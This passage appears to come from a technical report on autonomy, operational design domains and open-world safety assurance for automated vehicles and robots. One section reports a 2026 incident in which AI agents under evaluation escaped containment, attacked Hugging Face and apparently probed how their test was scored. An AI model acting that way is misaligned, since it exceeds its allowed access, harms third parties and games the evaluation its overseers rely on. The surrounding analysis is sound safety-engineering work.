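A robotic vacuum cleaner that occasionally gets stuck is at A1. If it learns to handle the floors in a flat and eventually no longer needs to be freed, it is at A2. The user may still give a system at A3 its initial goal, so the formula only works if the user does this before the first step.

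A1 includes both a system that needs input every two minutes and one that needs it every million minutes, or about once in 1.9 years. Kugele and colleagues therefore add a ratio α, the share of steps without input over a finite period. If a robotaxi asks its remote assistant for help every ten minutes and each step lasts one minute, α is 0.9. If it asks once in thirty days, α is about 0.99998. The ratio captures a difference that SAE's levels miss, but a click on "approve" lowers it as much as a complete change of route. Kugele and colleagues leave open how to measure the content of a message.

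They also assign autonomy to single functions rather than whole machines. A car can be autonomous in driving and heteronomous in playing music, because the passenger picks the songs. They therefore find "autonomous vehicle" too imprecise and note that SAE also advises against the phrase. J3016 also objects, on grounds closer to ISO/IEC's, that even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands and do not govern themselves.

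The following table applies the four definitions to three systems. Most entries are interpretations, since the sources discuss only some of these cases.

| System | ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO 8373 | Sifakis and Harel | Kugele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that someone sets once | Heteronomous | Some autonomy | Automated only | A2 or A3 |
| Robotaxi that serves one district unaided | Heteronomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | A3 |
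| Robotaxi that starts serving another city by itself | Autonomous | Not covered, because nobody intended the task | Autonomous, if it created the new goal to adapt to a change | A3 |

The thermostat shows a weakness in counting user input. Kugele and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness with an alarm clock, which technically reaches their upper levels despite being a very simple device. The last row matters more for safety. A robotaxi that gives itself a new task is autonomous for that reason under ISO/IEC 22989, but it falls outside the definition of autonomy in ISO 8373, which only concerns intended tasks.

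An assessor who reads "autonomous" in a maker's documents should therefore ask which meaning applies. If the maker means that no human intervenes, the evidence has to cover everything a human would otherwise do. If the maker means that the system weighs conflicting goals, the assessor needs to see how it ranks them, particularly whether saving fuel can ever outweigh braking. If the maker means that people rarely step in, the assessor needs records of those interventions and of what happens when nobody responds. If the system can change its own domain or goals, evidence about the present ones is no longer enough.

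### Subgoals, learning and updates

ISO/IEC's distinction between heteronomous and autonomous systems is harder to apply than it looks in the table. Suppose a pallet blocks the forklift's way, and its software decides to move that pallet before delivering its own. ISO/IEC defines planning as assembling a set of actions to reach a specified goal, which suggests that an intermediate step, such as moving the pallet, does not count as a new goal. If such steps did count, every route planner would be autonomous. If every choice were instead traced back to the designers, who wrote the rules for choosing, no machine could ever be autonomous.

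For safety purposes, a more useful question is whether the hazard analysis covered the subgoal. If the engineers considered a forklift that moves other pallets, including tall stacks with people behind them, the analysis already covers the detour. If they considered only a forklift that carries the pallet it was sent for, the detour is a new task in the same building. An assessor could reasonably treat this as a changed goal, even though the delivery order is the same.

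A truck that learns in operation to brake earlier on a damp floor changes its behaviour but not its goals or its domain, so it remains heteronomous. Its maker still has a lot to prove, because the truck braked differently when it was tested. The Bureau of Indian Standards text treats this adaptability as a separate consideration from the level of automation. It warns that learning systems can deviate from their initial specification, are difficult to validate, and may acquire entirely new functions. A truck that learned to use a short cut across the public yard would have changed its domain as well. Classifying a system as heteronomous therefore does not guarantee that it will stay the same after assessment. Later sections cover the limits that standards and laws place on learning after approval.

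A remote update can change a system greatly without making it autonomous. Suppose a robotaxi's maker sends out software that lets the whole fleet drive in heavy rain. The cars are still heteronomous, because the maker enlarged their domain. Sifakis and Harel point out that updating critical software over the air already departs from standard engineering practice. The maker would need new evidence about wet roads and sensors in the rain, as it would for a new car.

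The answer changes if no person approves the update. A maker's server could collect driving data, estimate the risk of driving in rain, and permit the cars to do so once the estimate falls below a threshold. Each car would still receive its domain from outside. But if the server counts as part of the system, as control-room equipment does in the railway example, the system has widened its own domain without external intervention. A maker could avoid the label "autonomous" by defining the system as the car alone, so the assessor should insist that the system include whatever can change the domain.

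### An agent that leaves its authorised scope

In July 2026, software agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that a large group of its own agents had probably done it, and published an account in August, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

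Whether these agents were autonomous in ISO/IEC's sense depends on how one reads the definition. They extended their operating domain to another company's computers, and nobody outside the group of agents made that decision. But the domain OpenAI intended for them never changed; the agents went beyond it. Whether they changed their goal is just as debatable, because finding out how the test was scored may have been a means to the goal the evaluators had set, which was to do well on it. One could accept all these facts and still describe the agents either as autonomous or as heteronomous agents that escaped poor containment.

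The definition of an autonomous system seems to depend on what the system can do rather than what it has permission to do, since the system must be "capable of" modifying its domain or goal. But ISO/IEC defines heteronomy by the conditions under which a system operates, so the two terms are not exact opposites, and the table has no row for systems that meet both definitions or neither. An agent that could change its goals but is currently under someone's control might meet both. A space probe with a fixed program that has permanently lost contact with Earth might meet neither, because it cannot change its goals and nobody controls it any longer.

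For a safety assessment, capability is a better criterion than permission. If permission were enough, a maker could make any system heteronomous by printing a prohibition in the manual. Permission still matters for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong, but it does not protect a person standing in front of the machine. The maker should have to show that the system cannot change its domain or goals by itself, much as the maker of the power press has to show that the tool cannot close while a hand is in the light curtain.

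This is much harder for some systems than for others. The forklift's software may contain no command for loading a new map, and an engineer can check this. An agent that writes and runs its own programs on a networked computer has no short list of possible actions to check, so most of the evidence has to come from the barriers around it. Its capability then depends on the installation as well as the software. The same agent could be heteronomous on a computer with no outside connection and autonomous on one with an open network, so certifying the agent alone would provide little information about either installation.

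### Should goal-changing systems perform safety tasks?

In *Closing the gaps*, a report on the assurance and regulation of automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) refer to increasing levels of automation rather than autonomy, because some readers might take "autonomy" to mean that a system can adapt its own goals. They believe nobody should consider such systems for safety-related tasks in "open and dynamic contexts", even if current technology made them feasible, because assuring that the evolving goals are appropriate would involve an "additional layer of uncertainty".

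Burton and McDermid give this reason in a single sentence, but the rest of their report helps to explain it. When the goals are fixed, engineers at least know what the system is for, though they may be unsure what safe behaviour would be in every situation, how the system will react to an unfamiliar event, and whether the evidence in the safety case is complete. If the goals can change as well, a good test result may only show that the system was good at meeting goals it no longer has. The exclusion also has a practical purpose because, together with a restriction to AI for specific tasks, it allows them to propose a way of introducing more automation step by step.

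As a general rule, it is too broad in at least one respect, because "modifying" a domain includes making it smaller. A robotaxi that detects a sensor fault and stops accepting night journeys without asking anyone has modified its own domain, and most assessors would welcome that. Narrowing a domain can still cause harm, for example by leaving a passenger on a dark road, but engineers can analyse a limited set of restrictions in advance. They can also analyse a system that switches between goals from a list, if assessors have already examined those goals one by one and in combination.

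In some environments, nobody can set a new goal in time. A rescue robot in a collapsed mine may lose radio contact and then find survivors it was not sent to look for. They could die if it is forbidden to change its task, so letting it do so should be compared with whatever rescue would otherwise take place, if any. People already have this freedom. A bus driver may abandon the timetable to take a collapsed passenger to hospital, and nobody thinks the licensing authority should have forbidden it. The analogy with machines is limited, however, because an examiner can assume that a licensed driver knows why a life matters more than a timetable, while no test gives comparable assurance about goals a machine might adopt later.

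Burton and McDermid allow for some exceptions. In a footnote they accept that people call some existing railway and factory systems "fully autonomous", in relatively controlled environments. They add that openness is a matter of degree, and that the amount engineers can safely manage will change as design and assurance improve. Their exclusion is therefore best read as a default for now, with the burden of proof on anyone who wants a system to choose new goals in an open environment. This is sensible for goals that nobody has listed or examined. Applying it requires recognising a goal-changing system before it operates, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that the developer's intentions are a poor guide to whether a system will change its goals.

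## Closed and open operating environments

A person or organisation outside a heteronomous system decides where it may work, and must describe that place well enough for engineers to base a safety argument on the description. This is feasible for the forklift's fenced warehouse but perhaps not for the public yard. Engineers call the first kind of environment a closed world and the second an open world. Logicians use the same terms for two ways of treating missing information, and their distinction makes it easier to see what an engineer assumes when a hazard is missing from a list.

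### What a missing entry means

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, asked what a program should conclude when a database contains no entry on a question. (The printed version dates from 1978.) Suppose an airline's database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse. Most people would conclude that it doesn't. Under the closed-world assumption, the program draws the same conclusion, by this rule:

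If the database does not prove P, assume that P is false.

Here P is any simple positive statement, such as "flight 103 goes to Toulouse". Under the open-world assumption, the program accepts only what it can prove, so the answer remains unknown.

Reiter's example has four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If a user asks who does not teach B, the program cannot name anyone under the open-world assumption, because no entry proves that c or d doesn't teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d. The closed-world assumption also saves work, because only four of the twelve possible teacher-student pairs are true and nobody has to enter the other eight.

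However, the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain", as Reiter puts it, and it can even produce a contradiction. If a yard's database records only that a cyclist or a pedestrian is behind the lorry, the program can prove neither "there is a cyclist" nor "there is a pedestrian". It therefore assumes that both are false, which contradicts the entry. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose statements each make at most one positive claim. A flight timetable is such a database. The airline also decides which flights exist and keeps the list itself, so a missing entry is good evidence that there is no such flight.

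### From missing facts to missing hazards

An operating environment is a closed world if someone has described all its safety-relevant conditions and physical or organisational measures prevent others from occurring. It is an open world if safety-relevant conditions can occur that nobody described beforehand. Engineers make the closed-world assumption when they treat every condition missing from the hazard analysis as impossible. If this assumption is wrong for a driverless forklift, someone may be seriously injured, so engineers need a reason to believe it.

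Let O be the set of safety-relevant conditions that can occur, D the set that the engineers have described, and T the set that they have tested. In a closed world, the engineers have described every safety-relevant condition that can occur (O ⊆ D), and a fence, a lock or an enforced rule prevents others from occurring. In an open world, O includes conditions that are not in D. An assessor has to treat an environment as open unless someone can show that O ⊆ D, because an unsupported assumption gives no protection.

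On the power press, the sets divide the possible conditions as follows:

- **In O, D and T:** a hand breaks the light beam at the speed that the engineers tested.
- **In O and D, but not T:** a hand moves more slowly than in any test. The press has more time to stop, so the test at the highest speed covers this case too.
- **In O, but not D:** a hand comes in from the side because someone removed a guard, which the analysis never considered.
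- **In D, but not O:** a hand moves faster than any human hand can. Preparing for it costs money but does no harm.

T is therefore nearly always much smaller than D, even in a closed world. This is acceptable if engineers can reason from the tested cases to the rest of D. They cannot reason this way about conditions outside D, because they do not know what those conditions are. A test on a real road may still expose the system to one by accident, and the engineers can then add it to D.

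*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) describes an open environment as one with infinitely many characteristics, interactions and effects, which nobody can express in a formally complete way. But infinity alone doesn't make an environment open. The speed of a hand also has infinitely many possible values, and a single upper limit covers them all. The difficulty arises when no finite set of limits and categories covers everything relevant to safety.

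The features of an environment that are relevant depend on the system as well as the place. Poddey and colleagues give the example of metal structures, which may be relevant to a car that uses radar. Heat radiation may be irrelevant to the same car if it has no heat sensor and heat does not disturb its other equipment. If the maker adds a heat camera, O grows even though the street has not changed. Strictly, then, a place is closed or open only for a particular system doing a particular task.

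*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that must land wherever it is when it loses its wireless connection, and so could come down on a delivery robot on the ground. The drone seldom loses its connection in a suburb, but concrete buildings weaken the signal in a city. One remedy is to have the drone land only on prescribed roofs, which the robot never reaches. This removes the robot from the drone's set O, even though the robot is still in the street.

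According to Putzer and Wozniak's *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, IEC 61508, its road-vehicle counterpart ISO 26262, and ISO/PAS 21448 (the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448) all implicitly assume a closed environment. Including ISO/PAS 21448 is debatable, because it explicitly addresses unknown hazardous scenarios. The claim does fit IEC 61508, which defines safety integrity relative to stated conditions.

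Some authors use "open" and "closed" differently. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, calls an autonomous system open if it is networked with other systems and closed if it is not. By this definition, a forklift that takes orders over a network is an open system even when it works in a closed operating environment.

### How an operational design domain is written

For road vehicles, the environment is usually described by the operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard mainly for SAE Levels 3 and 4, divides the ODD's attributes into three classes.

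Scenery covers everything that stays in place, including the road's type, lanes, edges and surface, junctions, bridges and temporary structures. It also includes traffic lights and movable bridges, although they change. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

The classification builds on *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), also known as PAS 1883, from the British standards body BSI. BSI withdrew that edition on 25 March 2025. Its successor, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503 and leaves out what that standard now covers.

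Whoever writes an ODD selects attributes from such a list and states which values are inside, outside, or inside only under a condition. For example, a car might be allowed to drive at 60 kilometres per hour on a dry road but only at 40 on a wet one. ISO 34503 requires objective boundaries, so "bad weather" is not enough. ASAM (2025), an association that writes data standards for vehicle development, released OpenODD, a machine-readable format that lets a program check conditions against the ODD.

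An objective boundary can still be hard to choose. An earlier ASAM concept paper gives the example of defining heavy rain as more than 5 millimetres per hour with drops larger than 1 millimetre. A downpour of slightly smaller drops would not count as heavy, although it might obscure a camera's view just as much. The period of measurement matters too. If 5 millimetres fall in five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly total is 5 millimetres, but the rate during the shower was 60 millimetres per hour. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, which sets out the scope of the new guide, therefore includes detailed examples of how wind and rain vary in space and time.

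The author of an ODD must also decide how to treat conditions that it does not mention. In ASAM's concept paper, a "restrictive" ODD excludes them, while a "permissive" one allows them, so a blank permissive ODD allows every condition in the underlying list of attributes. The restrictive version resembles Reiter's closed-world rule, because a missing entry counts as a no. The permissive version differs from the open-world assumption, under which a missing entry would count as "unknown" rather than as a yes. For a safety argument, the restrictive version is the more cautious choice, because forgetting an attribute limits the operator's service instead of exposing people to a condition that nobody considered.

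### The conditions the vehicle actually meets

An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, which may differ from real-world conditions. ISO 34503 has two further terms for these. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle will operate. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

Suppose a bus is designed for rain of up to 4 millimetres per hour, and its intended route gets 10 on a few days each year. The target domain is then partly outside the ODD, and the operator needs a plan for those days. If it is raining at 6 millimetres per hour now, the current domain is outside the ODD and the bus should not be carrying passengers. The later section on monitoring and fallback covers how a vehicle detects this and what it does next.

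The ISO standard is not entirely consistent about whether the ODD or the target domain is larger. It first describes the target domain as often larger, then says the ODD can generally be expected to be larger, and finally allows for both. The first statement makes sense as a description of what usually happens, and the second as a requirement for a service that is supposed to run every day.

The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, recommends tying each target domain to a specific location, while an operational design domain (ODD) may be generic and suit several locations. Part of the safety case depends on the location anyway, such as a review of dangerous stretches of the route, and HORIBA MIRA argues that much of the testing should take place on the actual route. A bus approved for one town would therefore need some new evidence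 in the next, even if both towns fit its ODD.

### An airport shuttle

The following table gives an invented ODD for a driverless shuttle that carries passengers between an airport terminal and a car park. The ODD is restrictive, so any condition not listed in the table is outside it.

| Class | Attribute | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Route | Service road between the terminal and car park C, in both directions |
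| Scenery | Road | Asphalt, one marked lane each way, two junctions, no roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight |
| Environmental conditions | Weather | Dry road, no rain, snow or fog, wind below 12 metres per second |
| Environmental conditions | Connectivity | Working data link to the control room |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Cars, buses, service vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians |
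| Dynamic elements | Shuttle | Speed under 30 kilometres per hour |

This domain is narrow. It resembles an example in Standardland's glossary entry *ODD*, a vehicle restricted to a set area, daylight and at most 25 miles per hour. On a dry afternoon the shuttle may still meet a suitcase that has fallen off a trolley, a child running after it, a sheet of silver packing foil blowing across the lane, or a man walking backwards while he films a plane. The domain is bounded but still open, because the conditions "dry, daylight, under 30 km/h" do not exclude any of these people and objects.

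An operational design domain (ODD) sorts situations by a limited number of attributes. A small example in ASAM's concept paper has four degrees of rain, three of wind and two types of road, which gives 24 combinations. An engineer can easily mark each one as inside or outside the ODD. The description is then complete in the sense that every moment of every journey belongs to one of the 24. But a calm, dry motorway with a mattress in the left lane belongs to the same combination as one without a mattress. If that combination is inside the ODD, the situation with the mattress is inside it too, although nobody has considered it.

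Adding "mattress" to the list of attributes would help only with mattresses. ASAM accepts that the list can never be exhaustive, so an ODD can be complete only relative to the list it uses. ISO 34503 likewise states that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the target domain.

Excluding mattresses from the ODD does not solve the problem either. The operator may learn from the exclusion that the shuttle is not designed to handle them, but a mattress can still end up on the road. The exclusion also gives the maker a new task, because the shuttle must recognise an excluded object before it can react to being outside its ODD.

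An ODD also leaves out behaviour, at least that of other road users. ISO distinguishes it from a scenario, which adds what the people and vehicles do. "Pedestrians" in the shuttle's table covers both a passenger waiting at a crossing and one who steps out while looking at a phone. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, analysts of a shuttle therefore consider scenarios such as pedestrian crossings, as well as roads, people and weather. They also consider changes during operation, such as the onset of heavy rain. Such an analysis would enlarge D considerably, but it would not prove that D contains all of O.

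The limits in the ODD are still useful. Suppose the shuttle takes half a second to react and then slows by 3 metres per second every second. It needs about 15.7 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour, but only about 5 metres from 15 kilometres per hour. If the sensors detect an object farther away than that and the software decides to brake, the shuttle can stop in time whether the object is a suitcase or a mattress. A speed limit can therefore reduce the danger from objects that nobody listed, but it does not ensure that the sensors will detect the silver foil correctly or that nothing will enter the lane less than 5 metres ahead.

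To close the shuttle's operating environment, the airport would have to fence the service road, replace the junctions with bridges and install doors at each stop that open only when the shuttle is there. The stated operating conditions, "dry, daylight, under 30 km/h", could stay the same.

### From a robot cell to a city street

Real operating environments differ in how strongly they are protected against conditions that their descriptions leave out. The table lists four environments, from most closed to most open.

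| Environment | What keeps undescribed conditions out | What would make it more open | What would make it more closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced robot cell | A fence, and a gate that cuts the power when it opens | A worker bypasses the gate switch, or the firm removes the fence so that people can work beside the robot | A roof over the cell, if parts could fly over the fence |
| Mine with access control | Gates, permits and trained staff | Visiting contractors, rockfalls, new haul roads | Separate roads for driverless trucks |
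| Motorway | Fences, slip roads, and a ban on pedestrians and cyclists | Roadworks, lost loads, drivers going the wrong way | A lane behind barriers for automated vehicles only |
| City street | Mostly traffic rules, which people break | Street festivals, new kinds of vehicle | Barriers that separate the vehicle from everyone else |

The robot cell's fence stops a visitor, a dog or a runaway trolley without anyone having to list what might be outside. The safety argument therefore depends on the fence and its gate, which can also fail. Suppose ten people a day pull at the gate while the robot is moving, and the lock gives way once in 10,000 attempts. Someone would then get in about once in 1,000 days, and the cell needs a better lock if that is too often.

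A mine depends more on people to keep its operating environment as defined. BSI's listing of a safety standard for autonomous mining and earth-moving machines (the standard's own term) refers to guidance on their safe use in "defined functional environments". A lorry driver who takes a wrong turn through an open gate may put a vehicle on the haul road that the definition does not include. However, one employer has authority over nearly everyone on the site and can quickly ban a careless contractor.

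Nobody has that authority over all motorway users. Fences and slip roads keep out most pedestrians, which makes a motorway easier to describe than a city street, but they do not keep out broken-down lorries or objects that have fallen off trailers. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) gives the example of a Level 4 motorway feature that drivers may use only on stretches without construction work. The feature must therefore detect roadworks early enough for a safe handover. Detecting roadworks is probably easier than driving through them, but the motorway remains an open environment.

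A city street adds more kinds of road users and more ways for them to behave. SafeTRANS, a German transport safety cluster, describes a feature for roundabouts that relies on other drivers mostly keeping to their lanes, and suggests disabling it in cities like Rome. Roundabouts with the same physical layout could have quite different safety-relevant conditions in different cities.

An environment can also move along this range while the system stays the same. Poddey and colleagues stress that an open environment keeps developing, so characteristics that nobody has seen before can appear after a product's release. For example, an ODD written before hired electric scooters arrived might list cyclists and pedestrians but not people standing upright and travelling at 20 kilometres per hour. Closed environments also change, such as when new roads are dug in a mine or a warehouse starts to admit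 visitors. But the operator usually decides on these changes and can have the safety argument checked first, whereas the maker of a system used on public streets may only learn of a change from a near miss.

### Combining the two classifications

The rows of the next table are based on the definitions of automation levels in J3016 and ISO/IEC 22989, and the columns on definitions from the literature on open environments. Features up to SAE Level 3 belong in the upper row.

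| | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| **A human does part of the task, supervises it or stands ready to take over** | A power press that an operator loads by hand. The maker has to prove that the press meets a complete specification and that the guards stay in place. | A car at SAE Level 2 in city traffic. The maker has to prove that the driver notices and corrects what the system gets wrong. |
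| **Highly automated** | A welding robot in a fenced cell. The maker has to prove that the robot meets its specification and that the fence and gate keep people out. | A robotaxi in one district of a city. The maker has to give grounds for confidence that the car copes with undescribed conditions by itself. |

The airport shuttle could occupy three of the four cells without any change to its software. With an attendant on board who watches the road and can brake, it belongs at the top right. If the airport removes the attendant, the shuttle moves to the bottom right, where no barrier keeps out undescribed conditions and no human can respond to them. If the airport then builds the fences, bridges and doors, the shuttle moves to the bottom left. This may cost far more than the attendant's wages, but certification then depends on a claim about fences and doors rather than a claim about everything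 that might appear on a road.

The table has no separate place for systems that are autonomous in ISO/IEC's sense. Those that can extend their own operating domain fit the left-hand column only if something physically stops them from leaving. Those that can change only their goals may not fit it either. Suppose the welding robot could decide to sort metal parts by throwing them into bins. The cell, the fence and the gate would be the same, but the engineers chose the fence's height for a robot that welds, so a thrown part could fly over it and hit someone. Because the conditions that matter depend on the task, a new goal can make a closed environment open. The cell would remain closed only if the engineers had described the hazards of every goal the robot might adopt, or had built an enclosure that would contain the effects of anything it did.

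## Why an open environment leaves the specification incomplete

The power press engineers listed the hazards, specified a safety function for each one, built it, and tested the result against the specification. On a public road, the list of hazardous situations is incomplete, so the specification engineers derive from it is incomplete too. A car can then pass every test and still do something dangerous that the specification doesn't cover.

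### Where the classical argument breaks

The first step is hard on a road because a hazard such as "the car hits a pedestrian" covers many different accidents, and engineers can't design against it until they know how it might come about. The pedestrian may step out from behind a van, lie in the road after a fall, or carry a mattress that hides everything but the feet. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) consider identifying hazards scenario by scenario the only realistic approach in such complex settings. Someone then has to judge whether there are enough scenarios.

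The next step is to write down the correct behaviour. According to McDermid and colleagues, the objectives of a system in an open environment can be defined only partly or implicitly. Their example is a person who drives from York to London and fills in the necessary details on the way. Nobody tells this driver what to do about a swan on the carriageway. The maker of a driverless car could write a rule for swans, but rules soon need exceptions. For example, "never cross a solid line" conflicts with "leave room for a cyclist". The maker could let the car cross the line if the other lane is empty, but would then need further exceptions for cases such as a bend ahead or a cyclist who has stopped.

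An incomplete specification also makes testing harder. Every test on the press had an expected result, but two competent engineers may disagree about whether the car should wait for the swan, creep past it or sound its horn. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody yet knows how detailed the description of the environment has to be, and that a cautious answer requires an impractical number of test samples. It concludes that established procedures, such as testing against requirements, become impossible for AI-based systems. That conclusion is too strong, because an engineer can still test whether a car stops at a red light and fail it if it doesn't. But a car that passes all such tests has only met its specification, which doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

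*What's Really Different with AI* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that much of the difficulty many engineers attribute to machine learning comes from the open environment. A car with hand-written software would also be affected, because its programmers would still have to anticipate unusual situations. The paper quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman's phrase that machine learning "breaks the Vee". The V is the usual drawing of a development process, which runs down from requirements to components and back up through the matching tests. Careful work on the way down gives engineers good reason to expect a safe system before testing starts, and the tests then confirm or refute this expectation. The paper accepts that trained models are hard to inspect and can react strongly to small changes in their input. But it argues that with or without machine learning, developers can reduce the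 uncertainty that comes from an open world but never eliminate it.

This argument is convincing for the specification but less convincing for testing. If engineers write the rule for swans themselves, they can read it and check where else it applies. With a trained model, they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned about large white birds.

### The semantic gap

Burton and McDermid call the difference between intended and specified functionality the "semantic gap". People's intentions for a system are implicit and ambiguous, and cover more than its explicit specification does.

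Verification compares a system's behaviour with its specification, while safety depends on how that behaviour compares with what people want in every situation the system may meet. For the press, the specified behaviour and the wanted behaviour are nearly the same, so a successful verification is good evidence of safety. A car on the road can meet situations that its specification doesn't cover, and nothing it does in them can make it fail verification.

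Burton and McDermid name three causes of the gap:

- The environment is complex and unpredictable. A specification might require the car to stay in its lane, and its authors may never have thought of a fallen tree that leaves only the opposite lane free.
- The system is itself complex and unpredictable, and so are its dealings with people and other machines. Two driverless cars that meet in a narrow street may each follow the rule "give way if in doubt" and wait for each other indefinitely.
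- Decisions pass from a human to the system, which lacks the human's understanding of their context. A driver who hears an ambulance behind knows that mounting the kerb may be acceptable. Someone who used to leave this to the driver's judgement now has to put it in writing.

The third cause explains why the gap widens as the level of automation rises. A specification can leave the fallen tree to the driver at SAE Level 2, but at Level 4 there may be nobody in the car to deal with it. Burton and McDermid warn that a gap in the specification can also create a gap in liability and moral responsibility, because it may be unclear who should have decided what the car would do.

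Schnitzer and colleagues use the same term but also count a model's learned parameters among the causes. Developers do not set these parameters directly, so they cannot guarantee that the model behaves as intended in every situation. Strictly, this is a difference between B and I that could remain even if S were complete. It also needs a different remedy, because better requirements narrow the gap between S and I but don't ensure that a trained model meets them.

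### Kinds of uncertainty

Burton and McDermid define uncertainty as any departure from the unattainable ideal of complete, deterministic knowledge of a system. They classify it by where it enters the safety argument.

Specification uncertainty is doubt about what counts as safe behaviour, how much risk is tolerable, or whether the operational design domain (ODD) is described completely enough. A possible example appears in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, about cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On faster roads, the cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. The cars evidently detected the hazard, but someone had to decide how certain a car must be about the water before it stops on a fast road, where a stationary car is also a danger.

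Technical uncertainty is unpredictability in the system's performance, for instance when sensors work badly in fog or the software encounters something unfamiliar. In another recall of Waymo's software, NHTSA says that the cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The planned update is meant to detect when a car is in such a zone, which suggests that the cars did not do so reliably. Small errors can also grow as they pass from one part of the system to the next. If the camera misses one cone in a row of traffic cones, the software may treat the gap as an open lane and steer into it.

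Assurance uncertainty is doubt about the safety argument itself. Suppose a maker shows in a simulator that its car brakes in time in heavy rain. The argument holds only if simulated rain disturbs the sensors as real rain does, which the braking test doesn't test. An argument can also become outdated when the roads, the software or the public's idea of tolerable risk changes.

Uncertainty can also be classified by how well people can describe what they don't know. It is statistical if they can put a probability on it. Braking distance on wet asphalt varies, for example, but engineers can measure it many times. In scenario uncertainty, people can describe what might happen but can't put a probability on it. Engineers can describe a police officer waving traffic through a red light with a torch, for example, without having any idea how often this happens in a given city.

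Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance that something relevant is missing. Suppose an automated car brakes hard on a motorway because it detects a red light, which is one of several traffic lights that the lorry ahead is carrying to a building site. If nobody on the project had thought of traffic lights as cargo, no scenario covered the event and nobody knew one was missing. Such examples can be given only in hindsight, because once an engineer has thought of the lorry, it becomes a scenario. According to Burton and McDermid, only measures from outside the system can resolve this kind of ignorance. In this example, the driver behind can report the misunderstanding, which the car has no means of recognising.

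### ISO 21448 and the four areas

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, mainly addresses faults, such as a broken cable or a programming error. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without such faults. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficiencies in a function's specification or performance. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using Level 2 automation.

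An insufficiency may remain harmless for years until a triggering condition occurs. Suppose a car's camera has trouble with strong contrast, and one evening the sun is low, the road is wet and a pedestrian in dark clothes is crossing in the glare. The camera works as built, but the car doesn't brake. The triggering condition is the combination of sun, water and dark clothing, and perhaps no two of these would have been enough. Burton and McDermid consider such combinations difficult or impossible to predict, unlike the obvious effect of bad light on a camera.

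The standard sorts scenarios into four groups, by whether the engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The pedestrian in the glare could belong to either hazardous group, depending on whether the engineers know about that scenario.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car meets a pedestrian on a crossing at noon, and tests show that it stops. | Area 2: the engineers know that the glare hides pedestrians. |
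| **Unknown** | Area 4: a street parade that nobody considered, for which the car happens to stop. | Area 3: the glare hides pedestrians, and nobody has noticed. |

The process is meant to shrink areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, by Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), describes the main steps clause by clause. Engineers first look for insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. In the example, they might find the glare by analysing how the camera works or by driving towards the evening sun. They then change the design, perhaps by adding a radar, or restrict the conditions in which the car may drive. Next, they plan how to check the results. They then test the known scenarios and finally search for unknown ones, using methods such as simulation and random variation.

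A scenario that this search uncovers moves from area 3 to area 2, and then to area 1 once the engineers have dealt with it. The number of known hazardous scenarios may therefore rise at first, which is a good sign. The scenarios left in area 3 at the end are by definition unknown, so the maker has to argue that they are rare enough or seldom lead to harm.

Restricting operation can be much quicker than changing the design. According to NHTSA's notice about the flooded lanes, Waymo tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps while the final remedy was still under development. These changes would reduce how often the cars encountered water but did not improve their ability to judge it.

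Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a quantitative criterion for when few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. Two makers could follow the same process, one stopping after a month and the other after five years, and both claim to have finished. They also point out that the argument that the remaining conditions are rare is uncertain, increasingly so for complex systems, and that the standard covers only technical limitations. Because some unknown triggering conditions will always remain, Burton and McDermid want systems that can withstand unforeseen events as well as identified ones.

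The standard can be defended for leaving the tolerable risk open, because no single number would suit both a slow shuttle and a lorry on a motorway, and because society, rather than a committee of engineers, should decide how much risk people must accept. Hodge and colleagues also associate the standard with a stopping rule, which is to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost far more than the safety benefit. Engineers can apply this rule to the glare by comparing the price of a radar with the accidents it would prevent, but the rule works poorly for area 3 because nobody can say what another month of searching would find. Makers still need a way to show that the remaining risk is below the tolerable level, and some turn to statistics from long test drives, which the next section examines.

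### Letting language models look for failures

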